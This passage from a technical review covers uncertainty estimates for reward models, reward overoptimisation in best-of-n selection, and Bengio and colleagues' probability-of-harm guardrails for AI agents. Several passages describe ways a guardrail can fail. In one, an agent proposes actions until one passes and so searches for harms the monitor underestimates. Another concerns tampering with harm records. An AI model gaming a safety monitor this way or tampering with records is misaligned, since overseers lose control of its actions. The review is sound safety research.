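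A penalty can also be computed without a posterior. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network reproduces them badly on unusual answers, so they subtracted its squared error from the reward. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested the penalty on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a language model with 3 billion weights.

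| Test questions | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on school mathematics. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, so using the reward model to choose among 512 answers was harmful. The small network's training target also affected the results. On GSM8K at n = 512, a version trained to reproduce a random network's features reached at most 74.9%.

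Yu and colleagues did not compare their penalty with a Bayesian one. Their result resembles one for image classifiers, where a detector that measured distance from the training images was better than the sampled posterior at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar. Both problems require a measure of unfamiliarity, and a posterior is only one way to get it.

### Comparing the uncertainty estimates

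*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to reward models: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer with a Laplace posterior. The researchers trained them on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of preference questions. The base models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, but the LoRA ensemble and dropout were run only on models with up to 4 billion. The main score rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones. A preference counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap.

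The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings but fell below the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, and did worse than adapters and dropout when it had not. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

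Two details of the comparison limit what it shows about posteriors. In the exact Laplace calculation, each preference comparison adds curvature in proportion to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the score difference. This factor is never more than 1/4, but the Bayesian layer in *RewardUQ* replaces it with 1 to save computation. This overstates the information in the data at least fourfold, and a tuned scaling constant has to make up for it. The calibration test also penalises intervals only for being too narrow, so an interval covering every possible value would pass.

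The members of an ensemble can agree on every comparison and still differ widely in their scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The researchers added a training term that keeps the scores centred on zero, so that these irrelevant differences don't count as uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better answers after optimisation. A method could separate confident from doubtful preferences well on ordinary answers but fail on the unusual ones that a long search finds.

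### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

When the aim is to learn, uncertainty about an answer's reward makes the answer more useful to ask about. Suppose we could ask a person for the exact reward of either A or B before choosing between them. Asking about B raises the expected reward of the final choice from 1.2 to 1.51, because we can still choose A if B turns out to be bad. Asking about A raises it by less than 0.001, so the same posterior as before leads to a different decision.

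In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) selected pairs of answers for labelling using a Laplace posterior over the roughly 512 weights in the last layer of a reward model. They drew a reward model from the posterior and took the answer it scored highest as the first of the pair. They chose the second by combining a high predicted score with high uncertainty about which of the two answers would win. The language model had 70 million weights, and another reward model labelled the pairs in place of a human annotator.

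With 1,400 comparisons, the best mixture predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% when pairs were random (averages of three runs). With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these came from a single run.

Every mixture beat random pairs in both experiments. But the random baseline did slightly worse with more data, so the results are very noisy, and the reported gains are for the best of five mixtures. In the larger experiment, the best mixture did not use the uncertainty criterion, and the one that used only that criterion came last. The posterior still influenced the choice of the first answer in each pair, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from knowing the uncertainty.

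### Bounding the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio and various coauthors have proposed using a posterior to block dangerous actions by AI agents. A guardrail program estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Suppose that two theories of the world have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and that they put the probability of harm at 0.001 and 0.3. The most probable theory alone gives 0.001. The average over both is

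0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12

With a threshold of 0.01, a guardrail that uses only the most probable theory allows the action, while one that averages over theories blocks it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents this averaging as a safety advantage of its proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. The system would average over all theories that can be written in a chosen language, with a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length.

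The true risk can be higher than the average. If the less probable theory is true, the probability of harm is 0.3, yet a guardrail that compares the average with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore use a theory that is cautious but still plausible. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by its probability of harm and choose the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.0006 and 0.12, so the guardrail uses 0.3.

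They prove that, with enough data, the probability of harm under the cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability. The proof assumes that the set of theories is countable, that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero, that no two theories are equivalent, and that the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. It doesn't establish how much data is enough.

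An agent's own actions affect what it observes, so it is unrealistic to assume that its observations are independent. For dependent observations, the paper ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories. In the example, the less probable theory stays if α is at most 0.4.

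This bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

The condition on α can be very strict. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the bound should hold with 95% probability, α must be below 5 in 100 million. The guardrail then has to account for extremely improbable theories, and for almost any action, at least one of them will probably predict harm.

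The paper's experiment shows this trade-off. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, learning from noisy rewards which of 1,024 equally probable reward patterns was the true one. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, even though the set of theories included the true one and the posterior was exact.

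In larger problems, nobody can compute the posterior over theories exactly, and finding the cautious theory takes a new search for every action. A complete theory of the world may also be too large to write down. Bengio and his coauthors suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior, much as prior-data fitted networks do, and list the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem. Overoptimisation occurs again if an agent proposes many actions until one passes, because it is then searching for actions whose harm the network underestimates.

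Data may also be unable to tell some theories apart. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. They make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so their relative probabilities don't change. With a small enough α, the cautious rule keeps both theories, and the guardrail can then reject a first attempt to tamper with the records.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the latest version of the proposal, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examine whether the network that approximates the posterior could itself become dangerous. They would train it on a fixed data set that separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true", and would never reward it for the consequences of its predictions. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of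 dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and how much training can increase that share. They argue that both are small for harms that require many coordinated errors, but the theorem doesn't give their values.

The guarantee is relative to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect approximation of the posterior may assign the hazard a low probability, and the guardrail will allow the action. The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computation. LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.
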